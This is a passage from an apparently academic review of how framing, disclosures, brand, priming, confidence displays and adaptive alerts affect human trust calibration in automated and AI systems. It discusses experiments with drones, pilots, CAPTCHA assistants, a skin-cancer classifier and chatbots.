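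### Positive and negative framing

Negative wording does not always lower trust. In the experiment with the camouflaged soldier, participants thought better of an aid after hearing how many mistakes it had made. "Right 80 times in 100" and "wrong 20 times in 100" mean the same thing, so an operator who reasons only from the number should reach the same estimate from either. If two groups given the different wordings reach different average estimates, at least one group must be miscalibrated on average. Framing is therefore a poor way to correct miscalibration, though it can help reveal it.

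A designer might still want to use the wording that mentions errors. If operators usually expect near-perfect automation, it might draw their attention to the 20 bad plans and bring their estimates down towards 0.80. But it would worsen the calibration of an operator who already thought the scheduler was poor. A designer who states both numbers together doesn't have to choose between the two wordings.

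Examples, like wording, can present a system's better or worse side. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI system for detecting skin cancer. Before the task, one group saw two predictions the system had made with high confidence, and another saw two made with low confidence. Their later trust in individual predictions averaged 0.70 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not differ significantly. The examples differed in confidence rather than correctness, so participants might have reacted more strongly if they had seen the system fail.

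### Describing what the system cannot do

Telling operators about the automation's limits is potentially more useful than telling them its average reliability, because they can then trust it in some situations and doubt it in others. A general warning that the system is imperfect does not tell them when to doubt it, and people often expect an automated aid to outperform them even after such a warning. Operators need to know what tends to go wrong and how to recognise it.

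Ventura and colleagues also tested the effect of disclosing a system's limits. Their participants, a sample chosen to resemble the UK population, each assessed 15 predictions about skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the system, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and they estimated its accuracy. The researchers combined the two trust ratings because they were almost identical.

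All participants heard in general terms how accurate the system was, then received one of five introductions. Those given the fullest one saw an example of a confident prediction and an unconfident one, and learned that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the system's answer about the same lesion.

| Introduction | Estimated average trust in a prediction (0–1) |
|---|---|
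| No examples | 0.67 |
| Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| One confident, one unconfident | 0.71 |
| One of each, plus the system's sensitivity to small changes | 0.73 |

People who learned about the weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, by about 0.06. The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' general readiness to trust and other characteristics. A separate questionnaire on trust in the system as a whole showed a similar difference, but it was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

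The higher trust cannot be attributed to the disclosure. Trust was only 0.02 higher than in the group that saw the same kinds of example without the disclosure, and the difference was not significant (p = .42). Most of the rise also appeared in that comparison group. Examples may have made the system seem more familiar, or a longer introduction may have seemed more candid. The study does show that describing a system's serious weaknesses need not lower trust, even when people have understood the description. A check before the task confirmed that the group given the disclosure differed from the others as the researchers intended.

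It is less clear whether trust moved closer to the system's performance. Ventura and colleagues compared trust ratings with six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases each person saw. The distance between ratings and benchmark differed significantly between the disclosure group and the group without examples on only three of the six. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had experienced. Since average ratings of 0.67 and 0.73 both passed this test, it does not show which is better calibrated.

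Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases influenced people more than the introductions did. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and the benchmarks, and the introduction added about 3%. But the set affects most of those distances even if nobody notices its quality. If everyone reports a trust of 0.70, and the system is 70% accurate on one set and 85% accurate on another, the distances are 0 and 0.15, so the set explains all of the variation although no one has responded to it. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which is still some evidence that the cases mattered but makes the contrast with the introductions much smaller.

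The design also made it hard for participants to act on the disclosed weakness. They saw one fixed prediction for each lesion, so they could not tell whether a slight rotation would have changed it. They also did not learn which predictions were correct, and their calibration did not measurably improve over the 15 cases. Telling participants which cases to doubt, then giving them feedback on those cases, would have been a stronger test.

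### Brand and reputation

Many people have an opinion of an automated system before anyone describes it to them, because they know who made it. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) surveyed 206 drivers in Japan about nine car brands. They asked the drivers to imagine that each brand sold a fully automated car that could drive on any road without supervision. The drivers rated their trust in the brand and then in its imaginary car, both from 1 to 7.

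Trust in the brand was closely related to trust in the car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65. The most trusted brand scored 1.60 points higher than the least trusted (4.75 against 3.15), and its car scored 0.83 points higher (3.91 against 3.08). The drivers read the same description of full automation for every brand and the same people rated all nine, so the difference must have come from the brands, not from the description or from some brands having more trusting respondents.

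The survey may still exaggerate how much brands matter. Drivers had no other information that distinguished the cars, and brand may matter most when people know little else. They had also just rated their trust in the brand, which encouraged them to answer consistently. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Forster and colleagues in which information about high reliability led to more trust in an automated car than information about low reliability did, but brand reputation had no effect.

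If a company's earlier driver aids have worked well, its brand gives drivers some reason to expect the next one to work. But people's opinions of a brand depend on much more than its engineering. In a second survey, Cui and colleagues asked 103 drivers to write down words they associated with five of the brands. For one well-known brand that drivers trusted only moderately, 23.6% of the words concerned recent unethical conduct. Drivers gave more varied associations for the two most trusted brands than for the least trusted one, for which nobody named a product. Drivers therefore seem to trust familiar companies more, and familiarity depends partly on advertising.

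The survey cannot show which brands' cars people overtrusted, because no fully automated car of the kind described was available to compare with the ratings. But it suggests that a single introductory text will not suit everyone. If a system with a true reliability of 0.80 is sold under two brands, buyers of one might initially estimate its reliability at 0.90 and buyers of the other at 0.70. A message that lowers both estimates by 0.10 would make the first group's estimate accurate but the second group's even less accurate. Giving both groups the reliability figure avoids this problem if they believe it.

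### Emotional images

Designers usually try to change trust by changing the product, for instance by giving an automated vehicle human features. An emotional prime instead puts the user in a good or bad mood, which is expected to carry over to their judgment of whatever they encounter next. *Manipulating users' trust of autonomous products with affective priming* applies this approach to the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, by showing people emotional images before they use it.

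*Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior* (Rice, Trafimow and colleagues, 2008) reports three experiments with positive and negative images. In the first, the images changed how much participants said they trusted others. In the second, the images also changed how participants behaved in a later task that called for trust, and the effect lasted for an extended period. In the third, the images did not affect visual search when trust in automation played no part, which makes a general change in alertness or effort a less likely explanation.

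*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* reports the opposite result for a decision aid. The study produced certain emotions in participants but found no significant relationship between those emotions and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. Participants' general readiness to trust strongly predicted their initial trust. Both results could be right if images affect trust without first producing a lasting emotion, or if only some emotions matter. So far, they give designers little reason to expect a dependable effect.

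A cheerful photograph shifts trust in the same direction whether the scheduler is 60% or 95% reliable, so even a dependable effect would not calibrate trust.

### Whether participants only say what the experimenter wants

Participants who read a glowing description of a system and then rate their trust in it can easily guess which answer the experimenter expects, so their ratings may rise even if their opinions have not. Psychologists call the hints that produce such answers demand characteristics. Cui and colleagues' survey is open to this objection because it relied entirely on ratings of imaginary products. The skin cancer study is less open to it because it paid a bonus to the 10% of participants who estimated the system's accuracy best, and because people who had read about a serious weakness did not give the lower trust ratings that one might expect if they were trying to please the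 experimenter.

In the Michigan study, the type of figure participants were given changed what they did but had no significant effect on their ratings. If they had been trying to please the experimenters, their ratings should have changed instead of their behaviour, because moving a slider had no penalty, while deciding badly when to check lowered their score and could reduce a cash bonus of up to five dollars. Some participants may have taken "97% of silences are right" as an instruction not to check. That would still be a real effect on behaviour, but it might be weaker in an ordinary workplace.

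Politeness does not as easily explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who compared participants' reliance on the aid with the optimal level. A participant who only wanted to appear trusting could rely on the aid more, but she could easily overshoot that level. She had to use the figure to come close to it. Rice and colleagues found that behaviour changed after emotional images, which is also more than a polite answer, but this is not comparable evidence of better calibration.

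Priming can change operators' behaviour without improving their performance. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) primed operators with remarks from former users. Clare found that frequent video game players performed 10% better after a prime that lowered trust than after one that raised it, but the British Psychological Society notes that performance across all participants did not differ significantly between the priming groups.

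## Alerts about the system's confidence or a change in conditions

An operator who knows that 20 of the scheduler's next 100 plans will be unsound still doesn't know which 20. An in-task alert can help her find them if something measurable distinguishes them from the sound plans. The scheduler may compute a low confidence for the plan it just made, or a sensor may detect a condition in which its plans are often bad, such as a failed radio link. The display reports this to the operator, who checks or replaces a plan she would otherwise have accepted. When the message clears, she goes back to accepting plans.

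An alert can fail at each step. The system may compute high confidence for a bad plan, and a sensor detects only the problems its designers anticipated. The operator may miss the message while re-routing a vehicle, or see it and not know what to do.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Many systems get a measure of confidence from the same calculation that produces the answer. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) used an AI assistant that reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to tell people from software. For each of five characters, a neural network assigns a probability to every letter and digit, and the assistant picks the most probable one. Its confidence depends on the product of the probabilities of the five characters it picks. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the product is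 0.59, but if one of them is only 0.3, the product falls to 0.20.

A network can assign high probabilities to the wrong letters, so this confidence figure can't be read as a probability of success. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore compared the assistant's confidence with its results on images whose answers they knew, and fitted a curve that converts confidence into a probability of success. Most of the converted values were close to 0% or 100%. In a pilot study, however, the raw confidence brought people's reliance closer to the assistant's ability than the converted values did, so Fukuchi and Yamada displayed the raw confidence.

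*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compares a confidence rating with a message about conditions, such as "it is uncertain how fog will affect UV speed" (UV means uninhabited vehicle). After reading the message, the operator still has to judge whether the fog matters for the plan. A confidence rating applies to the whole plan but doesn't show her what to check.

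### Why an average cannot follow changing reliability

Tatasciore and colleagues built an automated recommender that proposed which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. It was "highly" confident on half of the missions, and 90% of those recommendations were right. It was "somewhat" confident on the other half, and 60% of those were right, so its overall reliability was 75%.

As with the detection aid in clear weather and fog, an operator who knows only the overall figure is right on average but wrong about each mission, here by 15 percentage points. Better information about her own past results would not help, because 75% is already the correct average. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) similarly write in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people advised by AI systems under time pressure have to revise their trust when the system's performance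 fluctuates.

How much the operator loses by using the average depends on m, the share of missions she would get right by hand. If she always chooses the better option, her rates of success are:

with the average only: max(0.75, m)

with the confidence shown: ½ · max(0.90, m) + ½ · max(0.60, m)

| Right by hand | With the average only | With the confidence shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% (accepts everything) | 75% (accepts everything) | 0 |
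| 70% | 75% (accepts everything) | 80% (accepts only "highly confident" advice) | 5 points |
| 80% | 80% (does everything by hand) | 85% (accepts only "highly confident" advice) | 5 points |
| 95% | 95% (does everything by hand) | 95% (does everything by hand) | 0 |

The gain from the confidence display peaks at 7.5 percentage points, when the operator would get 75% right by hand. If she would get less than 60% or more than 90% right, even a perfectly accurate display makes no difference to results, because both levels of confidence lead her to the same choice.

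Errors in the display quickly erase the gain. Suppose the display shows the wrong level on a share e of missions, equally often in both directions, and the operator always follows it. If she succeeds 80% of the time by hand, her success rate with the display is 0.85 − 0.15e, so the display is useless when it is wrong a third of the time and harmful beyond that.

### Pilots and ice

The best-known experiment on displayed confidence is reported in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator, using a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen received continually updated information about its confidence. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a graph showed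 these pilots whether the aid's confidence was high, variable or low.

The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Ice on the tail can require roughly the opposite recovery to ice on the wings, so a pilot who persists with the wrong response can make a stall worse.

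These results cover what the pilots believed, what they did and what happened to the aircraft. They do not isolate the effect of the information's timing, because McGuirl and Sarter gave one group details about each case and the other only an overall figure. A group briefed on the kinds of icing that the aid handles badly would have made a closer comparison, although no briefing could have included the aid's confidence on each approach.

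The display also led to a new error. Tatasciore and colleagues report that a common strategy among the pilots was to disagree with low-confidence advice every time, including when it was correct. If there are only two options and the advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite is right 40% of the time. She would do better to follow the advice, and better still to look for other evidence if she has time. Doing the opposite makes sense only when the advice is wrong more often than right, and she can't tell that from the word "low".

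In an earlier icing experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with the command display. The experiment did not test confidence ratings, but a high rating attached to wrong advice would presumably make pilots even less likely to question it.

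### Taking back control of a car

In an automated car, the driver has to decide when to watch the road and when to take over. In 2013, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a display of seven bars in the instrument cluster, each standing for one level of the automation's uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than a control group and could also spend longer on activities other than driving.

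One would normally expect a trade-off between the two, because a driver absorbed in something else needs time to grasp what is happening on the road. The bars may have let drivers relax in easy conditions and pay attention in hard ones, as good moment-to-moment calibration should. If so, drivers could have relied on the automation more on average while also relying on it more carefully. But the bars might instead have worked as a simple alarm, drawing attention to the road at the right moment without changing drivers' trust. Comparing the bars with a plain warning sound played at the same moments could separate these explanations.

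*Automation Transparency*, a later driving-simulator study, also found that displaying uncertainty helped drivers calibrate their trust. Drivers adjusted their behaviour and eye movements to the several levels shown, and their takeovers were safer. However, the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other activities, whereas drivers in the 2013 experiment had more time for theirs. The two studies used different displays, and a display that a driver has to keep checking leaves her less time to look at anything else. She may end up monitoring it instead of the road, which would save her little attention.

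### When people use the confidence but do no better

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each. For each mission, students had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, then accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one. Sixty-seven students saw the recommender's confidence on the screen, and the other 64 did not. Those who saw it had learned in training that "highly" confident meant 90% and "somewhat" confident meant 60%. Everyone found out after each mission whether the recommendation had been right.

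| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| — "highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% |
| — "somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students who saw the recommender's confidence rating accepted more advice, right or wrong, and decided faster when the rating was high. Both changes in the lower half of the table were statistically significant. But the students' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones did not differ between the two confidence levels. The rating affected how willing they were to agree, but it could not show them which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong.

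The students also had little to gain from the confidence information. In practice missions without the recommender, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. If they had accepted all of the highly confident advice and made the other decisions themselves, they would have been right on about 86.5% of missions. The rates in the table imply that the group without confidence information was right on about 84%. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of two or three percentage points, though students who combined the advice with their own checks could in principle have gained more.

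Students did benefit from seeing how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account. They could see these details in half of the missions. When students had no confidence information, the details raised their acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, but did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a low confidence rating might prompt students to study the details more closely, which would have made the two kinds of information more useful together, but they found no such benefit.

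Earlier studies had mixed results. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, odds such as 39 to 1, or a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. Wiczorek and Manzey had better results with alarms that had an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high".

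People seem to rely on displayed confidence more when they can see less for themselves. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then reported 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that the image contained a target, and these figures matched how often a target was present. With the clearer images, the students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of trials respectively.

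Spain and Bliss regard this as well-calibrated behaviour, but they note as a drawback that the rate of false alarms rose with the aid's confidence. At 75% confidence, students reported a target in 63% of the images that had none, compared with 26% at 25% confidence. The rise is less worrying because the number of false alarms did not increase. Only 6 of the 24 images at 75% confidence had no target, compared with 18 of the 24 at 25%, so the students made about four false alarms at 75% confidence and about five at 25%.

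The students matched their answers closely to the aid's confidence, which made them less accurate than they could have been. At 75% confidence, they were right on about 70% of the clearer images, but they would have been right on 75% if they had reported a target every time. Psychologists use the term "probability matching" for choosing an option about as often as it is correct. People who match their reliance on an aid to its reliability in this way would do better to choose the likelier option every time, unless they have good evidence against it.

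The experiment also shows that a prime can change how people interpret an alert. Half of the students had heard that the aid was highly advanced and had excellent test scores, and half that it was obsolete and had poor ones. When the images were less clear and the aid's confidence was 50%, students who had heard the favourable description reported a target on 66% of trials, compared with 53% for the others (p < .05), although the aid's reports were equally informative in both groups.

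Recent studies of AI assistants often show participants the system's confidence without testing what effect this has. In the skin cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, for example, all five groups saw the system's estimated probability of melanoma, so there was no comparison group without it.

Fukuchi and Yamada varied how often an assistant showed its confidence. They had 151 people work through 60 CAPTCHAs and decide, for each one, whether to type the answer themselves or leave it to the assistant. The assistant read half of the images correctly overall, but it did much better on the kinds of image it was trained on. Depending on the participant, its confidence appeared on anywhere from none to all of the images, chosen at random. The more often the confidence appeared, the better people's choices matched what the assistant could do.

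At least two differences could explain the contrast with the vehicle missions. The assistant was usually almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, so its confidence separated the cases far more sharply than ratings of 90% and 60% did. People also had to choose before they saw the assistant's answer, while the students could inspect the recommended plan. The measures differed too, since Fukuchi and Yamada scored how well people divided the work, and a better division may save typing without producing more correct answers.

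### Announcing a change in conditions

Operators can stop noticing a confidence display that is always visible. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants used a drone to inspect roads for potholes, either checking by eye or leaving the inspection to the drone's automation. Bad weather then made the automation less reliable than the participants. They could clearly see and hear the change in weather, and a reliability indicator showed a large drop. Participants who received no additional message still relied on the automation about as much as before.

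A lack of information probably doesn't explain the operators' behaviour. They may not have looked at the indicator, or they may have seen the drop without realising that they should now inspect by eye. A message that appears only when something has changed is harder to overlook, and it can include an instruction to inspect by eye.

In the MIT master's thesis *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, Forsey-Smerek (2022) proposes a rule for designing such alerts.

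A cue appears when a change in the environment or type of task significantly affects how much the user should trust the automation. Small fluctuations and irrelevant changes don't trigger one.

The rule doesn't define a significant effect, but whether reliability falls below the operator's own accuracy is a better guide than how far it falls. Suppose an operator gets 70% of plans right by hand. If the scheduler's reliability falls from 95% to 75%, she should keep accepting its plans, and a cue would interrupt her needlessly. If it falls from 75% to 65%, she should start planning by hand, although the drop is only half as large. A designer who knows roughly how well operators do unaided could reserve cues for changes that cross that level.

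Forsey-Smerek tested the cues in person with 64 participants, who worked with automation in a simulated mission where conditions changed. Participants generally reported that the cues were helpful but not required. They found cues less useful when the cues appeared too often, at inappropriate times. Forsey-Smerek concludes that designers must time any kind of trust cue carefully if it is to keep influencing behaviour. That inference is reasonable, but a lower opinion of the cues does not by itself show that people ignored them.

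Forsey-Smerek couldn't draw further conclusions about whether the cues improved calibration because of problems with how the experiment was run. The thesis therefore supports the rule as a design idea and gives some evidence about frequency, but it doesn't show that situational cues work.

"Not required" also doesn't establish whether participants could have managed without them. A later analysis of their strategies found that mistaken ideas about how the automation worked, along with individual biases, significantly affected how well they calibrated their trust. People who misunderstand the automation have trouble judging whether they need help. They may also misread a cue that names a new condition without explaining its effect. For example, an operator who believes that the scheduler plans around failed radio links will see no reason to change anything when she learns that links have failed.

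Showing operators fewer messages can worsen their decisions if the wrong ones are left out. In the CAPTCHA experiment, people's choices got worse as Fukuchi and Yamada randomly left out more of the confidence ratings. They then tried a program that used each person's earlier choices to predict whether a rating would bring her reliance closer to the assistant's chance of success. The program left out ratings that it predicted would make little difference. When it chose which ratings to show, the number shown had little effect on the quality of people's choices. The 52 people who worked with the program were recruited separately from the other 151, so differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result.

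## Alerts triggered by the operator's own over- or under-reliance

Designers can tie an alert to the operator's behaviour, so that it appears only when she seems to rely on the automation too much or too little. By contrast, a message that the radio links have failed appears whether or not she is still accepting the scheduler's plans, and she doesn't need it if she has already switched to planning by hand. To tie alerts to her behaviour, the system has to estimate what she believes or how she will act, and it needs a standard for deciding when she is wrong.

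### Inferring trust from a choice

Okamura and Yamada proposed such an alert in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, which reports the drone experiment where participants kept relying on automatic inspection in bad weather. Their method uses two true probabilities and the operator's estimates of them:

| | True value | Operator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automation succeeds | r | r̂ (her trust) |
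| Operator succeeds by hand | m | m̂ (her self-confidence) |

They then define:

overtrust: r̂ > m̂ and m > r

undertrust: r̂ < m̂ and m < r

An operator who leaves a task to the automation presumably expects it to do better than she would, so her choice shows that r̂ is greater than m̂. The system doesn't have to ask her for a rating, and only has to estimate whether she or the automation would actually do better.

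This definition is narrower than a positive or negative calibration gap because it includes only errors that lead the operator to the wrong choice. No alert appears if she overestimates the automation but is still right to use it.

The rule can also misidentify the operator's error. An operator may know that the automation succeeds only half the time but think she would succeed 40% of the time by hand, when the true figure is 75%. If she uses the automation, the rule classifies this as overtrust, although her trust is accurate and her mistake is underestimating herself. Advice to work by hand would help her, but a message that the automation has become unreliable would not, because she already knows that.

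People also have reasons to use automation besides its accuracy, such as saving time or effort. Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for these by multiplying m by a factor γ, which is below 1 when the operator would rather not do the task herself. For an operator who is busy with something else, a γ of 0.6 would lower an m of 0.75 to 0.45, so automation that succeeds half the time would count as a reasonable choice. They proposed this factor as an extension and did not test it.

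### What happens when reliability drops

In this example, automatic inspection succeeds 90% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a storm. The operator succeeds 75% of the time by hand in either. The storm begins after the sixth inspection. Under Okamura and Yamada's rule, a choice is wrong if the operator picks the automation when she would do better herself. A cue appears if her current choice and at least one of her previous two were wrong.

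| Inspection | Automation succeeds | Operator's choice | Wrong choice | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | Automatic | No | No |
| 7 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | No |
| 8 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 50% | Manual | No | No |
| 10 | 50% | Automatic | Yes | Yes |

The cue appears just after the operator has made her choice, so it comes too late for inspection 8. By then she has left two inspections to the automation that she should have done herself, which means 0.5 fewer correct inspections on average. Waiting for a second wrong choice avoids interrupting her over a single slip, but she would never see a cue if she used the automation for every third inspection throughout the storm.

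The rule for undertrust is the reverse. If the operator keeps inspecting by hand after the storm passes, a cue prompts her to consider the automation again. The cue is useful because she may otherwise see no evidence that the automation has recovered.

### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online and analysed data from the 116 who inspected at least 15 points on the drone's route in time. The other 78 had steered the drone off course. Participants learned beforehand that people got about 75% of manual inspections right, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather. The success rate of automatic inspection changed as in the example above.

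One group received no cues. When the rule detected overtrust, the others received one of four kinds: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea." The tone played once, and the other cues stayed on the screen for two seconds.

The experimenters measured how well each person and the drone together distinguished damaged from undamaged road, using a quantity called sensitivity, or d′:

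d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of potholes reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact roads reported as damaged. The function z converts each rate to a position on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

| Cue | Participants | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
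|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Text | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Animated drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The storm figures cover inspections 10 to 15. Manual inspection rose significantly in all four groups that received cues, but not in the group without them. In the storm, only the text group inspected by hand significantly more often than the group without cues, and only its d′ was significantly higher (p = .04). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = .18).

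The accuracy figures still fit the changes in behaviour. Participants got about 86% of manual inspections right in the storm. If the group with cues inspected by hand 63% of the time and the automation got half of the rest right, the group would be right 73% of the time overall, close to the 72% observed. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without cues, which scored 60%. With six inspections per person in the storm, a real difference of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

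The text may have worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, as Okamura and Yamada suggest, while a triangle or a tone only signals that something is wrong. The text was also close to an instruction, so participants may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone, which the experiment did not measure separately. By inspection 15, the rule was detecting overtrust in only 7% of the text group, down from 48% at inspection 9. It was still detecting overtrust in at least half of each of the other three groups, so many people saw several cues and carried on as before.

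The loss of participants weakens the comparison. If the five groups each began with about 39 people, the triangle group lost more than half of its members and the text group only a quarter. The remaining members of each group may therefore have differed in more than the cue they received.

The experiment tested whether a cue changes behaviour once automation is known to be the worse choice. The experimenters set the automation's success rate and assumed from the weather that people would do better, which was true on average. A system in real use would have to estimate both success rates itself as conditions changed, and the experiment did not test whether it could. Okamura and Yamada propose estimating the automation's rate with sensor models and the operator's with practice runs.

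*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) describes two further simulated drone experiments. In one, conditions alternated so that participants were likely to trust too much and then too little, or the reverse. In the other, participants steered a semi-autonomous drone continuously instead of making separate choices. Okamura reports that the method was effective in both experiments, which extends the evidence to undertrust and continuous control.

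### Whether the trigger matters

In the first drone experiment, no group saw the text balloon at the start of the storm regardless of what they were doing, so the storm alone might have been as good a trigger as the participant's behaviour. To find out whether the trigger matters, an experiment would have to compare messages that depend on the participant's behaviour with the same messages shown every time.

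In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) made that comparison with an AI assistant. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked on 30 problems. They gave their own answer, saw the assistant's recommendation and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

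The doctors' trust in the assistant predicted their next decision. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% when it was higher.

In the experiments that followed, a trust rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation on the next problem, giving one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. Other groups saw counter-explanations on every problem or on none. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. When trust was high, triggered counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and improved final accuracy by 8–20% compared with showing none. Showing them on every problem helped less and, when the assistant was overconfident, left people with high trust worse off than showing none. Explanations supporting the recommendation, triggered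 by ratings below 5, reduced rejection of correct advice.

This is better evidence than the drone experiment that an alert should depend on the person, but the groups are not strictly comparable. Explanations can change later trust ratings, so the moments of high trust may involve different people and problems in each group. The trigger also responds to the level of trust, not to miscalibration, so a rating of 9 would set it off even if the assistant deserved that much trust.

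Asking someone who is supervising four vehicles to rate their trust after every decision is impractical. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to infer trust from people's interactions with the assistant, but could not identify moments of high and low trust accurately enough. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) reports good predictions of drivers' trust from bodily signals, but concludes that the predictions must improve before anyone can use them on the road.

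### Predicting the next choice

A rule that waits for wrong choices cannot prevent them. The program that Fukuchi and Yamada built to select confidence ratings for its users predicts each choice before the person makes it. For every CAPTCHA image, it estimates how likely the person is to leave the image to the assistant if she sees the assistant's confidence (q₁) and if she doesn't (q₀). It compares both figures with p, the assistant's chance of reading the image correctly:

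benefit of showing the confidence = |q₀ − p| − |q₁ − p|

The program shows the assistant's confidence rating if this benefit reaches a chosen threshold. (Fukuchi and Yamada print the inequality the other way round, but their explanation and examples fit this version.) In one case, the assistant had an 85.4% chance of success. The predicted probability that the participant would use the assistant was 34.9% without the rating and 65.7% with it. The rating was therefore expected to reduce the gap between the chance of success and the probability of use from 0.505 to 0.197, a benefit of 0.308. The rating appeared, and the participant correctly left the image to the assistant.

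The predictions come from a neural network trained on the choices of the 151 people who had seen ratings at random. It uses which images a person has seen, what she chose, and whether her own answers matched the assistant's. At best, it predicted 81.6% of choices correctly.

In one of the program's errors, a participant had watched the assistant misread three images in a row and had begun typing the answers himself. The next image had a blue background. The assistant usually read such images well, and most people left them to it. The program predicted a 96% chance that he would leave this one to the assistant, whether or not he saw the rating, so it withheld the rating. He typed the answer himself, although the assistant would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned too much from the background colour and too little from the person's recent experience.

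The program has passed a test with real users. Its advantage over random omission was larger when there were fewer ratings (p = .007).

However, its standard for good reliance is questionable. The program tries to bring the probability that a person uses the assistant close to the assistant's chance of success, which amounts to probability matching. It also ignores how well the person would do alone. People in the experiment were right 84.4% of the time when they typed the answer themselves, so a person who cared only about accuracy should never use an assistant with a 60% chance of success. Yet the program would count never using it as a larger error (0.6) than always using it (0.4). Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that a better version would compare the assistant with the person.

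### Comparing trust with estimated trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares estimates of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and displays a message when the calibration gap between them is too large. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. When trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than the threshold, users saw a reminder to check the output carefully. If trust was too low by the same margin, they saw a message that the system generally performed well.

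Whether the user accepted each answer accounts for about 85% of the trust estimate, and the user's ratings account for the rest. The trustworthiness estimate depends on a hidden human observer, who judged the chatbot's answers and sometimes introduced errors on purpose. Ding and colleagues have built the calculation and the warnings, but their system cannot assess its own trustworthiness.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps, and the gap between their trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness exceeded the threshold on 103 of them. Much of this came from the design, which set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness to 0.925, its score on a general knowledge test. Users' initial trust averaged 0.658, and all 15 counted as undertrusting before they received an answer. However, a general test is a weak indicator of how well a chatbot handles a particular legal dispute.

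The order of updates produced another kind of doubtful alert. In one session, the observer marked an answer as flawed before the user had seen it. Estimated trustworthiness fell to 0.492 while her estimated trust stayed at 0.876, so the system registered severe overtrust. After she read the answer, her estimated trust fell to 0.650.

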